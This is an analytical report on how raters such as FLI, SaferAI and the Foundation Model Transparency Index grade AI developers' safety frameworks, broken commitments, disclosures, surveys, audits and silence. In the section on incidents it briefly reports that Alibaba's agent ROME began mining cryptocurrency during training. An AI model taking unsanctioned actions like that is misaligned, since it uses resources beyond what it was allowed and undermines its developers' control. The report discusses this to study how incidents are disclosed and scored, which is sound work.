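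Some original promises may have been badly designed, and a company that finds this out should be free to correct them, but its explanation matters. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with extensive public reasoning for its 2026 change, while xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without a clear justification. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous acceleration of AI research used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but now refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates. A rater has good reason to treat Anthropic's change more leniently than the xAI and Google DeepMind changes, because readers can examine Anthropic's reasons and reject them. But an explanation does not replace the lost commitment,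 so the score for the framework itself should fall by the same amount with or without one.

The fall can be hard to see in a domain grade. Between July 2025 and July 2026, FLI's grades for frameworks rose at all four companies that had weakened their pause commitments, which were arguably their most important promises. Anthropic went from a C to a B-, OpenAI from a C to a C+, Google DeepMind from a D+ to a C, and Meta from a D+ to a C-. The grades are not strictly comparable, since SaferAI supplied the earlier ones and FLI's reviewers the later ones. The companies had also filled out other parts of their frameworks.

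### A kept low promise and a broken high one

Suppose two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each release ten models. Alder promises to have outsiders test all ten and does so for six. Birch promises outside tests for four and has all four tested.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Releases with a promised outside test | 10 | 4 |
| Releases that outsiders tested | 6 | 4 |
| Share of promises kept | 60% | 100% |

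A rater who grades promises puts Alder far ahead. One who grades actions also puts Alder ahead, but by less, and one who grades reliability prefers Birch. A rater could also combine actions and reliability by giving a point for each test and deducting points for each broken promise. Alder ran six tests and broke four promises, so a half-point deduction gives it 6 − (4 × 0.5) = 4, the same score as Birch. Any larger deduction puts Birch ahead.

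Alder should score higher for how safely the two companies have worked so far, since six tests are better than four unless the models it skipped were the most dangerous ones. Its broken promises matter for predicting what it will do next. A legislature deciding whether to regulate outside testing or trust the companies needs to know that Alder delivers only 60% of what it announces. Alder's promises may also have done harm if they persuaded legislators that a law was unnecessary. A rater would do better to publish separate scores for conduct and reliability than to choose one deduction to cover both.

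When two companies behave the same way but only one broke a promise by doing so, that one should rank lower. If both release a model without a model card, and only one had promised to publish a card, that company has also misled people.

Heavy penalties for broken promises have the side effect of making companies promise less. California's law already pushes in this direction, because it fines companies for violating their own frameworks, and a vague framework gives them less to violate. SaferAI pushes the other way by scoring firm wording above discretionary wording. Promises are poor evidence of conduct, but the best argument for continuing to grade them seems to be that it gives companies a reason to make written commitments that others can hold them to.

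A kept promise is also more informative when the developer lost something by keeping it. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The refusal is far better evidence that Anthropic takes its limits on those uses seriously than any wording in its policies. It is not strong evidence about Anthropic's other commitments, including the pause commitment that the company withdrew in the same month.

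### When good and bad conduct coincide

In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues looked for documented steps that companies had taken, not just promises. They also had to decide how to score a step when the company's other conduct undercut it. They gave Meta the point for its promise to work on protecting children because it had partnered with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual exploitation. They awarded the point even though, as they note, end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such exploitation.

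Their reason was consistency. The White House never defined what protecting children meant, so they credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, whatever else the company did. If they had instead judged Meta's overall effect on children, scorers could have argued endlessly. Encryption, for example, hides abuse from investigators but also protects ordinary users' privacy, and the companies had promised to protect children and advance privacy in the same sentence.

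The drawback of this approach is that a small good deed can earn the same point as a serious effort. FLI's reviewers, who consider a company's overall record, judged Meta more harshly on the same subject. One called it "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. Wang and colleagues could not have counted anything after their cut-off at the end of 2024, but under their rules a verdict would not have cancelled the point anyway.

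Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard on some other indicators. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and all received a point for joining a forum where they could share information. A second point was for having a forum that does share information on risks. Membership of the consortium did not automatically earn this point, because it was not clear that the consortium shared such information. Only seven companies earned it, mostly through their membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Giving separate points for taking a promised step and for using it, as they did here, avoids some of the problem with Meta's point without judging the whole company.

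A company may keep a commitment without changing its behavior, since it may have promised what it was going to do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed their behavior.

### Benchmarks, incidents and whistleblowers

The case for grading conduct is that a company can improve its framework faster than it can change its record. FLI concluded in 2026 that stated commitments were an unreliable proxy for actual practice, after reviewers found gaps between what leaders say and what their companies do at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Its grades for xAI and Alibaba Cloud show that the choice can change which company ranks higher. xAI earned a D for its framework, slightly above the D- given to Alibaba Cloud, which has none. On current harms, Alibaba Cloud received a C-, partly because its benchmark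 results were better than reviewers expected. xAI received an F, after reports that users had generated sexual images of children with Grok and had used it to undress people in photographs. Alibaba Cloud scored higher overall, with 0.87 to xAI's 0.65.

Whistleblowing shows a similar gap between policy and conduct. Stelling and colleagues give xAI 75% and OpenAI 25% for the protections their frameworks promise to employees who report violations. FLI's reviewers also had evidence of how companies had treated employees, and they thought several companies' conduct did not match their policies. For example, they considered Meta's policy to be of reasonable quality but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbade a former employee to criticise it.

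Benchmarks have the advantage of testing every company's model on the same questions, but they measure little more than a minimum. FLI itself treats benchmark results as a floor, and one of its reviewers regarded passing them as "basic functionality". Other reviewers noted that models with strong scores have still been involved in serious harm.

Incidents are closer to what readers care about, but much of the evidence comes from lawsuits, and a complaint gives only one side's account. FLI's reviewers cited the case of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide and whose family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Until a court examines the claim, a rater knows only that the family made it and how OpenAI responded. The jury finding against Meta deserves more weight because jurors heard both sides. A settlement deserves little more weight than the original complaint, since companies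 settle for many reasons. A rater could state in advance how much each stage of a case counts, which would make it easier to revise a grade when a court rules.

The number of lawsuits also depends on the number of users. If Alder has 500 million users and five suits, and Birch has 20 million users and one suit, Birch has five times as many suits per user. The rate is the better guide to how careful each company was, though total harm matters to the public.

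Counting incidents can also discourage companies from disclosing them. Alibaba reported that the agent ROME started mining cryptocurrency during training, and a company that kept quiet about a similar event would have a cleaner record. FLI's reviewers noted the incident but credited Alibaba for disclosing it and dealing with it properly. FLI's indicator covers both what happened and how the company responded, and the response is often easier to attribute to the company than the incident itself.

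Responsibility for how a model is used is hardest to attribute when the customer is a military. During the American campaign against Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab reportedly killed around 120 children, and press reports linked Anthropic's model to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If he is right, Anthropic kept its promise, even though its model may have contributed to the deaths. A panel working from press reports cannot establish what the model did, but it can judge Anthropic's own decisions, such as selling to the military on terms that left its chief executive unable to say how the model was used.

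The Minab case also shows how uneven such evidence is. Several of the nine companies have sought military work, but FLI reports that its reviewers explicitly weighed that work only for Anthropic.

Records of past harm are least useful for the largest risks. Suppose developer Alder has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and developer Birch has a 0.1% chance. Over two years, Alder has a 98% chance of a clean record and Birch has a 99.8% chance. Alder is ten times as dangerous, but both will almost certainly have clean records. Raters cannot wait for the records to differ when one failure could kill a very large number of people.

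For these risks, a rater has to rely on promises, processes and actions. Actions are the best evidence, especially those that lose the company money or time, such as delaying a release to finish a test or restricting access to a model it could have sold to everyone.

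## Public information and evidence supplied by the company

A rater that grades a company's actions instead of its promises still usually learns about those actions from the company itself, often through a system card. It can also read journalists' reporting, question the company, or rely on someone with access to the company's records. These sources differ in who decides what the rater sees and who can check it.

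| Source | Who controls it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The company, which decides what to publish | Anyone can check the wording, but few can check whether it is true |
| Journalism and leaks | Reporters and their sources | Reporters, and readers if the documents come out |
| Survey answers | The rater picks the questions, and the company picks which to answer | Anyone can read them if the rater publishes them, but few can test them |
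| Reports written for the rater | The rater lists the items, and the company writes the text | The same as for survey answers |
| Confidential evidence | The company, which decides what to show | Only the rater |
| Audit | The auditor, within the access it has negotiated | The auditor; outsiders can judge only its methods and independence |

SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the White House study rely on public information. FLI adds a survey, and the FMTI uses reports that companies write for it. None of the five relies on confidential evidence, and FLI asks companies not to send any because it publishes every answer.

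Journalism is valuable because companies do not control it. FLI credits investigative reporters with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. But reporters follow some companies much more closely than others, and people usually leak documents because something has gone wrong. A rater that relies on press reports may therefore mark a company down partly because it gets more coverage. The White House study avoided this problem by ignoring press reports, but it therefore missed whatever companies chose to hide.

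### What happened when FMTI began asking

The first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) used the same indicators but different sources of evidence, so comparing them helps show how the source affects scores. In October 2023, the researchers searched the internet for information about ten developers, which scored 37 out of 100 on average. For the next edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 developers to write reports on the same 100 indicators and kept the same standard for earning a point. Fourteen agreed, and their average score was 58.

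The reports contained previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Some of it was insufficient to earn a point, so it raised the average score by 14.2 points, from 43.7 to 57.9.

The set of companies had also changed. Cohere and Inflection refused to take part, and six new companies joined. The eight that stayed rose by 19 points on average, to about 58, so they must have averaged about 39 in 2023, two points more than the original ten. New disclosures account for about 14 points of the 21-point rise, or two-thirds, and the change of companies accounts for about two. The remaining five or so points could have several causes. Five of the eight returning companies submitted a different model, which they may have documented better, and the 2023 search may have missed information that was already public.

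Three companies reported on the same model in both years, which allows a cleaner comparison.

| | 2023, public search | 2024, company report |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs (Jurassic-2) | 25 | 75 |
| Meta (Llama 2) | 54 | 60 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4) | 48 | 49 |

AI21 Labs went from last of the three developers to first with the same model, Jurassic-2. The model scored 0% on computing power in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and 86% in the new edition six months later. AI21 had disclosed the carbon emissions from training and, while the researchers were preparing the new edition, had published its first model card for Jurassic-2. OpenAI's only new disclosure was a clarification about detecting machine-generated text.

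AI21's 50-point rise in the FMTI is a real improvement by that index's standard, because the information is now public. A company's safety rating could rise in a similar way without any change in its practices, as xAI's rating from SaferAI could have.

Public criticism after the first edition might also have pushed companies to disclose more. Bommasani and colleagues looked for this by comparing returning companies with new ones, as earlier researchers had done with face recognition systems. In that earlier work, the systems that researchers had already criticised improved, while newly tested ones had the old faults. In the FMTI, the six newcomers averaged 57.5, almost the same as the returning companies' average. This suggests the request for a report mattered more than the earlier criticism, although four of the six newcomers release their model weights openly, and such companies tend to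 score higher.

Company reports did not make the scoring more reliable. Two people scoring independently agreed on 85.2% of scores in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024, although the researchers had hoped that direct statements would leave less room for interpretation.

The reports also introduced some problems. In 2023 the researchers sometimes found public text that earned a point the company had not expected. In 2024 they accepted the company's judgment in such cases and scored a zero. Each company also chose its own flagship model, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company could pick the one it had documented best.

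### Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025). One company that refused said it was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The researchers had seven company reports and wrote six more from public sources.

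| The company wrote the report | Score | The researchers wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Anthropic | 46 |
| Writer | 72 | DeepSeek | 32 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Alibaba | 26 |
| Google | 41 | Mistral | 18 |
| Amazon | 39 | Midjourney | 14 |
| OpenAI | 35 | xAI | 14 |
| Meta | 31 | | |
| **Average** | **54** | **Average** | **25** |

The 29-point gap exaggerates the benefit of writing a report, because companies that agree to write one may be more open anyway. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something public, such as model weights or terms of use. The researchers could find these releases without help, so a company's own report should make little difference. The companies that wrote reports still averaged 4.6 points out of six, compared with 3.5 for those that didn't.

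These figures suggest that self-selection accounts for roughly half of the 29-point gap, though six indicators are a small basis for the estimate. The companies that did not write reports earned 76% as many points on the six indicators as those that did. If that ratio held on all 100 indicators, they would have averaged 41 instead of 25, and self-selection would explain 13 of the 29 points. If the difference is scaled up instead of the ratio, 1.1 points out of six becomes 18 out of 100, and self-selection would explain 18 of the 29.

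Three companies that sell mainly to other businesses, IBM, Writer and AI21, also account for most of the gap. Without them, the other four that wrote their own reports average 36.5. Anthropic scored higher than all four with a report that the researchers wrote, although it commented extensively on the draft. Every company could respond to its first score, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points during this stage, so a company that declines to write a report can still gain from talking to the rater.

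IBM's score of 95 may partly reflect how closely it followed the examples it was given. In 2025 the researchers gave companies an example of a satisfactory disclosure for each indicator, and Wan and colleagues note that almost every IBM disclosure copies the example's format. The information may be just as useful in that form, but a company that writes its disclosures to fit the scoring scheme will tend to score higher than one that discloses similar facts in its own way.

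Experts searching public information also miss things. For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues also ran an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found for eight. People still had to check its findings, because some only looked relevant. Claude 4 is now an old model, so a current agent would probably find more, and the effort of searching is becoming a weaker reason to rely on companies' own reports.

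Asking companies for information seems most useful for facts they have but see no reason to publish. In the White House study, five of 16 companies had published enough about the security of their model weights to earn any points. In the 2025 FMTI, eight of 13 disclosed their measures against theft. The two studies used different companies and criteria, but Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to disclosures that companies made for the index. Anthropic and Google both earned the point, although they had cited security when declining to disclose other information.

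### FLI's survey

FLI combines public evidence with a survey it sent to companies on 20 April 2026. The survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, six on outside testing before release, three on the use of models inside the company, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Most questions are multiple choice with room for comments, and companies may skip any of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the previous one.

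Some answers contained facts missing from the companies' public documents. FLI asked whether each company had released the same version of its model that went through final safety testing. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had modified the model and described all the changes in its documentation, but it wrote in its comment that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and had not mentioned them in the model card. A reviewer who read only the multiple-choice answer would have wrongly concluded that the documentation covered every change. FLI's published table also lists this comment, with its references to Gemini, under OpenAI's name, apparently by mistake. Readers can catch such errors because FLI publishes the answers.

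New questions in 2026 covered companies' ties to their outside testers. OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it. It did not list Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, which also tested GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind said it pays its testers, but never on condition that they reach a particular conclusion. Both companies have the final say on what their system cards include about the tests, and OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests. The tests still have value, but a reviewer grading independent testing should give more weight to a tester that takes no money from the company and can publish what it likes.

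Other answers added little. When asked whether it must notify the authorities about an unacceptably dangerous model, Google DeepMind quoted its published framework, under which it only "aims" to share information. FLI also asked roughly how many technical staff worked on safety teams, and only Z.ai gave a number, which was more than ten. That looks small, but the larger companies gave no figures to compare it with.

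Answering FLI's questions can also hurt a company. OpenAI admitted that its own staff had started using the model before its outside testers finished, and FLI criticised this. xAI may also let staff use a model before outside testing is finished, but it did not answer, so FLI had no admission to criticise.

FLI cannot verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. For example, FLI asked companies how much of their safety frameworks they had put into practice. Google DeepMind answered that it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta that they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI that the work was still in progress. Google DeepMind may be ahead, or OpenAI may apply a stricter standard to itself. If reviewers accept the answers as they stand, they give the most credit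 to the company that claims the most progress, whether or not it is ahead.

Meta publishes only a summary of its whistleblowing policy, but it told FLI that the full policy protects employees who report loss-of-control risks or misleading statements about what its models can do. Outsiders cannot read the full policy to confirm this, but they can check OpenAI's answers against its policy, which is public.

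### Credit for answering

Returning the survey is one of the ten indicators in FLI's information-sharing domain. This gives companies a reason to answer, and a company willing to take questions from critics is arguably more accountable than one that ignores them. But FLI campaigns for AI regulation, and a company that tests its models carefully might refuse to cooperate for that reason. Not responding can also lower a company's score both on this indicator and on every other indicator where its answers would have helped.

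The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places in July 2026, with an average score of 1.83. The other four averaged 0.58. Most of that difference must have causes other than the survey, since Anthropic and OpenAI also publish far more than Mistral does. But the survey could have decided fifth place, where Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.88 to 0.87. If five reviewers graded information sharing and one raised Z.ai from D to D+ for returning the survey, that grade would rise by about 0.3 and the domain average by 0.06. The overall score averages six domains, so it would rise by 0.01, which equals Z.ai's lead.

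FLI could avoid this by dropping the indicator and judging the answers only on their content. Companies would still have a reason to reply, because a good answer could raise their grades elsewhere.

### The case for public evidence alone

A rater that uses only public evidence treats companies equally in one respect, because none can improve its score by lobbying the rater or assigning staff to fill in forms. The AI21 case shows how much that can matter. The rater also doesn't need companies' permission, so it can cover those that refuse to cooperate, which are often the ones readers most need to know about.

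Another argument for using only public information is that outsiders can replicate the scores. Bommasani and colleagues require companies to state facts explicitly, even obvious ones, so that anyone could score the same text and reach the same result. This is a good argument against confidential evidence, but a weak one against surveys and reports, because a rater can publish those. Once the FMTI has published IBM's report, a reader can check IBM's scores more easily than if the same text were on IBM's own website, because the reader does not have to search for it. Bommasani and colleagues themselves wonder whether information counts as transparent if finding it takes a systematic and laborious search.

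Relying on public evidence also treats companies less equally than it seems to, because it shifts the advantage from companies that answer questions well to those that publish a lot. This is partly why SaferAI stopped reading system cards and papers.

The main objection to relying on public information is that it leaves out too much. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that it rarely gives enough detail about the exact conditions of a test or about whether the results would hold elsewhere. It also doesn't reveal whether a company softened or withheld bad results. A survey can supply some of the missing detail about test conditions, but it is little help with withheld results, because a company that left them out of its system card is unlikely to report them to FLI.

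A rater could combine the two approaches by scoring the public evidence first, then adding what companies supply, and publishing both scores. Bommasani and colleagues came close to this in 2024 by marking which points came from new information. Roughly half the points for AI21, Aleph Alpha and Writer did. FLI already highlights survey answers in the evidence it gives reviewers, so it could ask them for two grades, one with the answers and one without. This would add work for reviewers, but it would show readers how much of a company's lead comes from cooperating with the rater.

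### What an audit would add

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside experts verify companies' safety and security claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information". These auditors would examine model internals, the training process, how computing power is allocated and minutes of internal decisions, and would interview staff. Financial auditors already work this way, reading documents that the public never sees and publishing a conclusion. Some of the paper's many co-authors work at organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from its recommendations, though that is not a reason to reject the argument.

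They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the audit involves | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | Recommended now for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
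| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and wider coverage of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit could settle some of the questions that FLI's survey leaves open. An auditor with access to Google DeepMind's records could check whether the company has fully implemented its framework and compare the model it tested with the one it released. The auditor could also inspect how the company protects its model weights without requiring it to publish the details.

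The levels also show why a rater shouldn't treat an audit as a yes-or-no indicator. At AAL-1 the auditor still depends on the company for much of what it knows, so it could miss a result the company deliberately hid. Until AAL-4 becomes feasible, no audit will fully remove FLI's need to assume that companies are honest. A rater could record each audit's level, date and scope, and give a company-wide AAL-2 audit more credit than an AAL-1 audit of one model.

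The date of a piece of evidence matters because AI systems change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, for example after the company updates a model. They want each conclusion to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to expire when one of them stops being true. A rater that publishes twice a year would need to check whether earlier audits still apply.

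Readers also have to trust the auditor, who is usually paid by the company and may want to please it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditing and industry, and that a separate body supervise the auditors. They also want auditors to choose their own tests. They write that developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. The publication terms in OpenAI's survey answers are an example.

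Auditors would give outsiders the word of a better-informed and more independent party instead of the company's, but outsiders still could not examine the evidence. Under the proposal, boards and some regulators would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or redacted version. Raters would have less material to interpret, and their grades would depend more on how good the auditors were.

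### What the law requires

Under the European Union's rules, companies give information mainly to the EU's AI Office, and the Code of Practice only encourages them to consider publishing what they document. Wan and colleagues report that the underlying legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026. As of December 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole Code and xAI had signed part of it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had not signed, though the law still applies to any company that offers its models in the EU.

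Because so much of this evidence goes only to the AI Office, a rater can learn little about what a company does from its signature. Mistral signed the whole Code and scored 18 on the FMTI. Training data is an exception because the law requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use. Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to raise FMTI scores on training data.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is more useful to raters because it makes frameworks public. It does not require an independent audit, so the evidence is still the company's own account, but the threat of fines gives raters more reason to believe a commitment in a published framework than an answer to a voluntary survey. TechNet, an industry group, opposed the bill partly because disclosure could expose trade secrets or make security weaknesses worse. That worry is reasonable for some details,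 and it is also a reason to require audits, since auditors can check those details without publishing them.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires yearly outside audits from 2028. In July 2026 FLI listed it with the California law among state laws that were in force or due to take effect. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the most to disclose, both endorsed the bill. How much the audits help raters will depend on what the auditors can examine and how much of their findings becomes public. A published summary of which commitments the auditors checked, and which ones the company had failed to keep, would give raters evidence that none of them has now, while a one-line statement that the company passed would add little to what it already says about itself.

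## How to score what a company does not disclose

Until auditors can inspect companies, every rater will find no information on some criteria. Most raters score those criteria as zero, but that zero can reflect any of four situations.

When a rater finds no evidence of a practice, the company may not follow it. Readers tend to assume this, and sometimes the evidence supports them, as with the human uplift trials that Anthropic did not run on Claude Opus 4.7. Or the company may follow the practice and keep it secret. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and it is unlikely that AI21 had stopped keeping track of its processors. A company may also have published the evidence somewhere the rater did not look.

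Finally, the evidence may be too unclear to judge. Stability AI's model card describes red-teaming without distinguishing between tests by staff and outsiders, so Wang and colleagues gave the company a zero for internal red-teaming in their study of the White House commitments. Salesforce also got a zero despite carrying out 19 internal red-teaming exercises, because nothing showed that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

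### Zero, omission, estimate or range

Suppose a rater assesses a fictional developer, Alder, on ten criteria. The rater finds evidence that Alder meets four and fails two, but finds nothing on the other four.

| Treatment of the four undisclosed criteria | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as unmet | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 4 / 6 | 67% |
| Estimate, giving each a 30% chance of being met | (4 + 4 × 0.3) / 10 | 52% |
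| Publish a range | 4 / 10 to 8 / 10 | 40% to 80% |

The first two methods are also estimates, although raters seldom present them that way. A rater who scores the undisclosed criteria as zero assumes that Alder meets none of them. A rater who leaves them out gets the same result as one who assumes that Alder meets two-thirds of them, the same share it meets of the criteria that outsiders can see.

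The best argument for counting undisclosed criteria as zero is that it never rewards concealment. If the rater leaves those criteria out, Alder can raise its score from 67% to 100% by hiding the evidence of its two failures. If they count as zero, hiding the failures doesn't change Alder's score, which it can raise only by showing that it meets more criteria. If the rater reports a range, hiding the failures raises the top from 80% to 100% but leaves the bottom at 40%, so it wouldn't mislead a cautious reader who looks at the bottom.

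A range most accurately describes what the rater knows, but it may not produce a ranking. If Birch meets five criteria and visibly fails five, it scores 50% under every method. Birch then ranks ahead of Alder if the rater scores undisclosed criteria as zero and behind Alder if the rater leaves them out, so a range doesn't show which company ranks higher. An estimate does, but the rater then has to defend an estimate of 30% to a company that says the true figure is 100%.

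Wang and colleagues give reasons for their scores, so these methods can be tried on a real company. Nvidia earned 15 of 30 points, or 50%. For eight of the 15 points it missed, they found no public sign of the practice. For the other seven, they found some evidence but judged it insufficient. For example, some safety test results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Leaving out the eight points gives Nvidia 15 / 22, or 68%. A range would run from 50%, if Nvidia earned none of the eight, to 77%, if it earned all of them.

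Even the division into eight and seven is open to dispute. Nvidia sells clients services for detecting insider threats but does not clearly disclose that it uses them itself. This case is one of the seven, but it could just as well count as silence.

### Scores for model-weight security

Wang and colleagues count only what companies themselves publish, with a few exceptions such as a government list of consortium members. This rule matters most for the commitment to secure model weights, which has three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two points each, and Amazon and Google one each.

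The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The five companies together scored eight of a possible 48 points, or 16.7%. The higher figure corresponds to 11 points because it includes three for Palantir, which received full marks by default because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. The text still lists Palantir among 11 companies with 0%, a count that fits the 17% average but should be ten if the average is 22.9%. The lower figure is the better measure of disclosure, since Palantir did not earn its three points by disclosing anything.

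In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call this "systemically poor performance" on the commitment. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that companies published little about it. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep its promise on weight security without telling the public how.

OpenAI scored zero for detecting insider threats. Beside that score, the researchers cite an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". If OpenAI filled that job, it probably had at least part of a detection programme, but a press report could not earn the point.

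Wang and colleagues argue that it is fair to give a company zero for what it does not disclose, because companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. They add that the companies made their promises publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. This control is a real advantage, since a company can often fix a zero by adding a paragraph to its website, but it also means that the score partly measures willingness to publish.

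The main objection is that publishing details of a company's security can make the company less secure. The researchers reply that at least one company met each indicator. But no company met all three, and one company's decision to publish something doesn't prove that publishing it was harmless.

A better reply is that the indicators require companies to disclose very little. OpenAI earned a point by describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can use sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic earned one by indicating that it has an insider-risk programme. A thief would gain little from either fact. The objection would be much stronger if a rater asked which behaviour sets off an alarm or which engineers can copy the weights.

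Even a question as modest as whether a company has an insider-threat programme carries some risk. If every company with a programme announced it, thieves could work out which companies had none. A confidential audit would avoid this.

A range would help little here. A zero under this rule never shows that a practice is absent, so the industry's range on weight security would run from 17% to 100%.

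### Leaving out the question or the company

FLI avoids some of these problems by building its indicators around what outsiders can see. It looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models instead of how much they spend on protecting model weights. These are different subjects, because a company could test thoroughly whether its model can break into a bank and still keep the weights on a poorly guarded server. FLI's reviewers do get some information about weight security from the companies' frameworks, but only in the form of promises. They praised Google DeepMind for using security levels based on work by the research organisation RAND.

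Dropping a question for every company is fairer than dropping it only for those that don't answer, because no company gains on its rivals by hiding something. But the rating then omits an important subject, and a company that discloses good security gets no credit for it. The case for dropping the security of model weights is also weaker now, because a rater could compare the measures against theft that companies disclosed in the 2025 FMTI, though not their spending.

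When the leading companies publish something, FLI's panel treats another company's failure to do so much like a zero. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F for risk assessment after reviewers found little or nothing of substance to assess. It makes some sense to drop a question that almost no company answers but mark companies down for not answering one that their main competitors do. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can all publish tests for dangerous capabilities, the need for secrecy is a poor explanation for why a rival publishes none.

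Under one of SaferAI's two rules, a practice that a company's safety framework doesn't mention scores zero. The score is unambiguous as long as readers remember that it describes a document. For example, Stelling and colleagues gave seven of 12 companies 0% on involving internal auditors. Some of the seven may have internal auditors who examine their AI work, but their frameworks don't mention them.

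Stelling and colleagues do not score companies that have not published a framework. They list in a footnote six companies that promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one and have not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Cohere, which did publish, is last in the table with 8%. A company with a weak draft could therefore avoid last place by not releasing it.

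Giving the six companies zeros would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%. It would also suggest that SaferAI had read six terrible frameworks, when it had none to read. A better solution would be to list the six directly under the ranking as companies that promised a framework and did not publish one. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, would need a separate line.

FLI grades companies even if they have no safety framework. It gave Mistral and DeepSeek an F for safety frameworks, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Reviewers gave some credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic. If those commitments included the Seoul pledge, Z.ai got credit for promising a safety framework that it then failed to produce.

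### No reported whistleblower cases

Sometimes the missing evidence would count against the company. FLI's reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which have no published whistleblowing policy. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that these companies also had no reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation. FLI itself says the lack of reports does not demonstrate robust accountability.

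The reviewers who saw little to evaluate had the better argument. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each punish four employees for raising safety concerns. If journalists uncover half of the cases at Alder and one in 20 at Birch, readers can expect to hear of two cases at Alder and probably none at Birch. A company that frightens its staff enough may also have no whistleblowers to punish. A clean record is better evidence of good conduct at a company that reporters follow closely and where employees have a safe way to complain.

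The three companies' clean records do not seem to have raised their grades much, since all three received an F for governance. Alibaba Cloud received a D-, even though reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. The governance domain also covers company structure, so outsiders cannot tell how the disagreement affected the grades.

An unpublished whistleblowing policy can lower a company's score twice, because FLI has one indicator for whether the policy is public and another for how good it is. A company that doesn't publish its policy fails the first indicator by definition, but the policy's quality remains unknown. Reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable once the company had described the unpublished parts in FLI's survey, so a rater that had scored those parts zero for quality would have been wrong.

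### When silence is evidence of absence

Economists have an argument for treating nondisclosure as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods tend to reveal it, because buyers assume the worst of those who don't.

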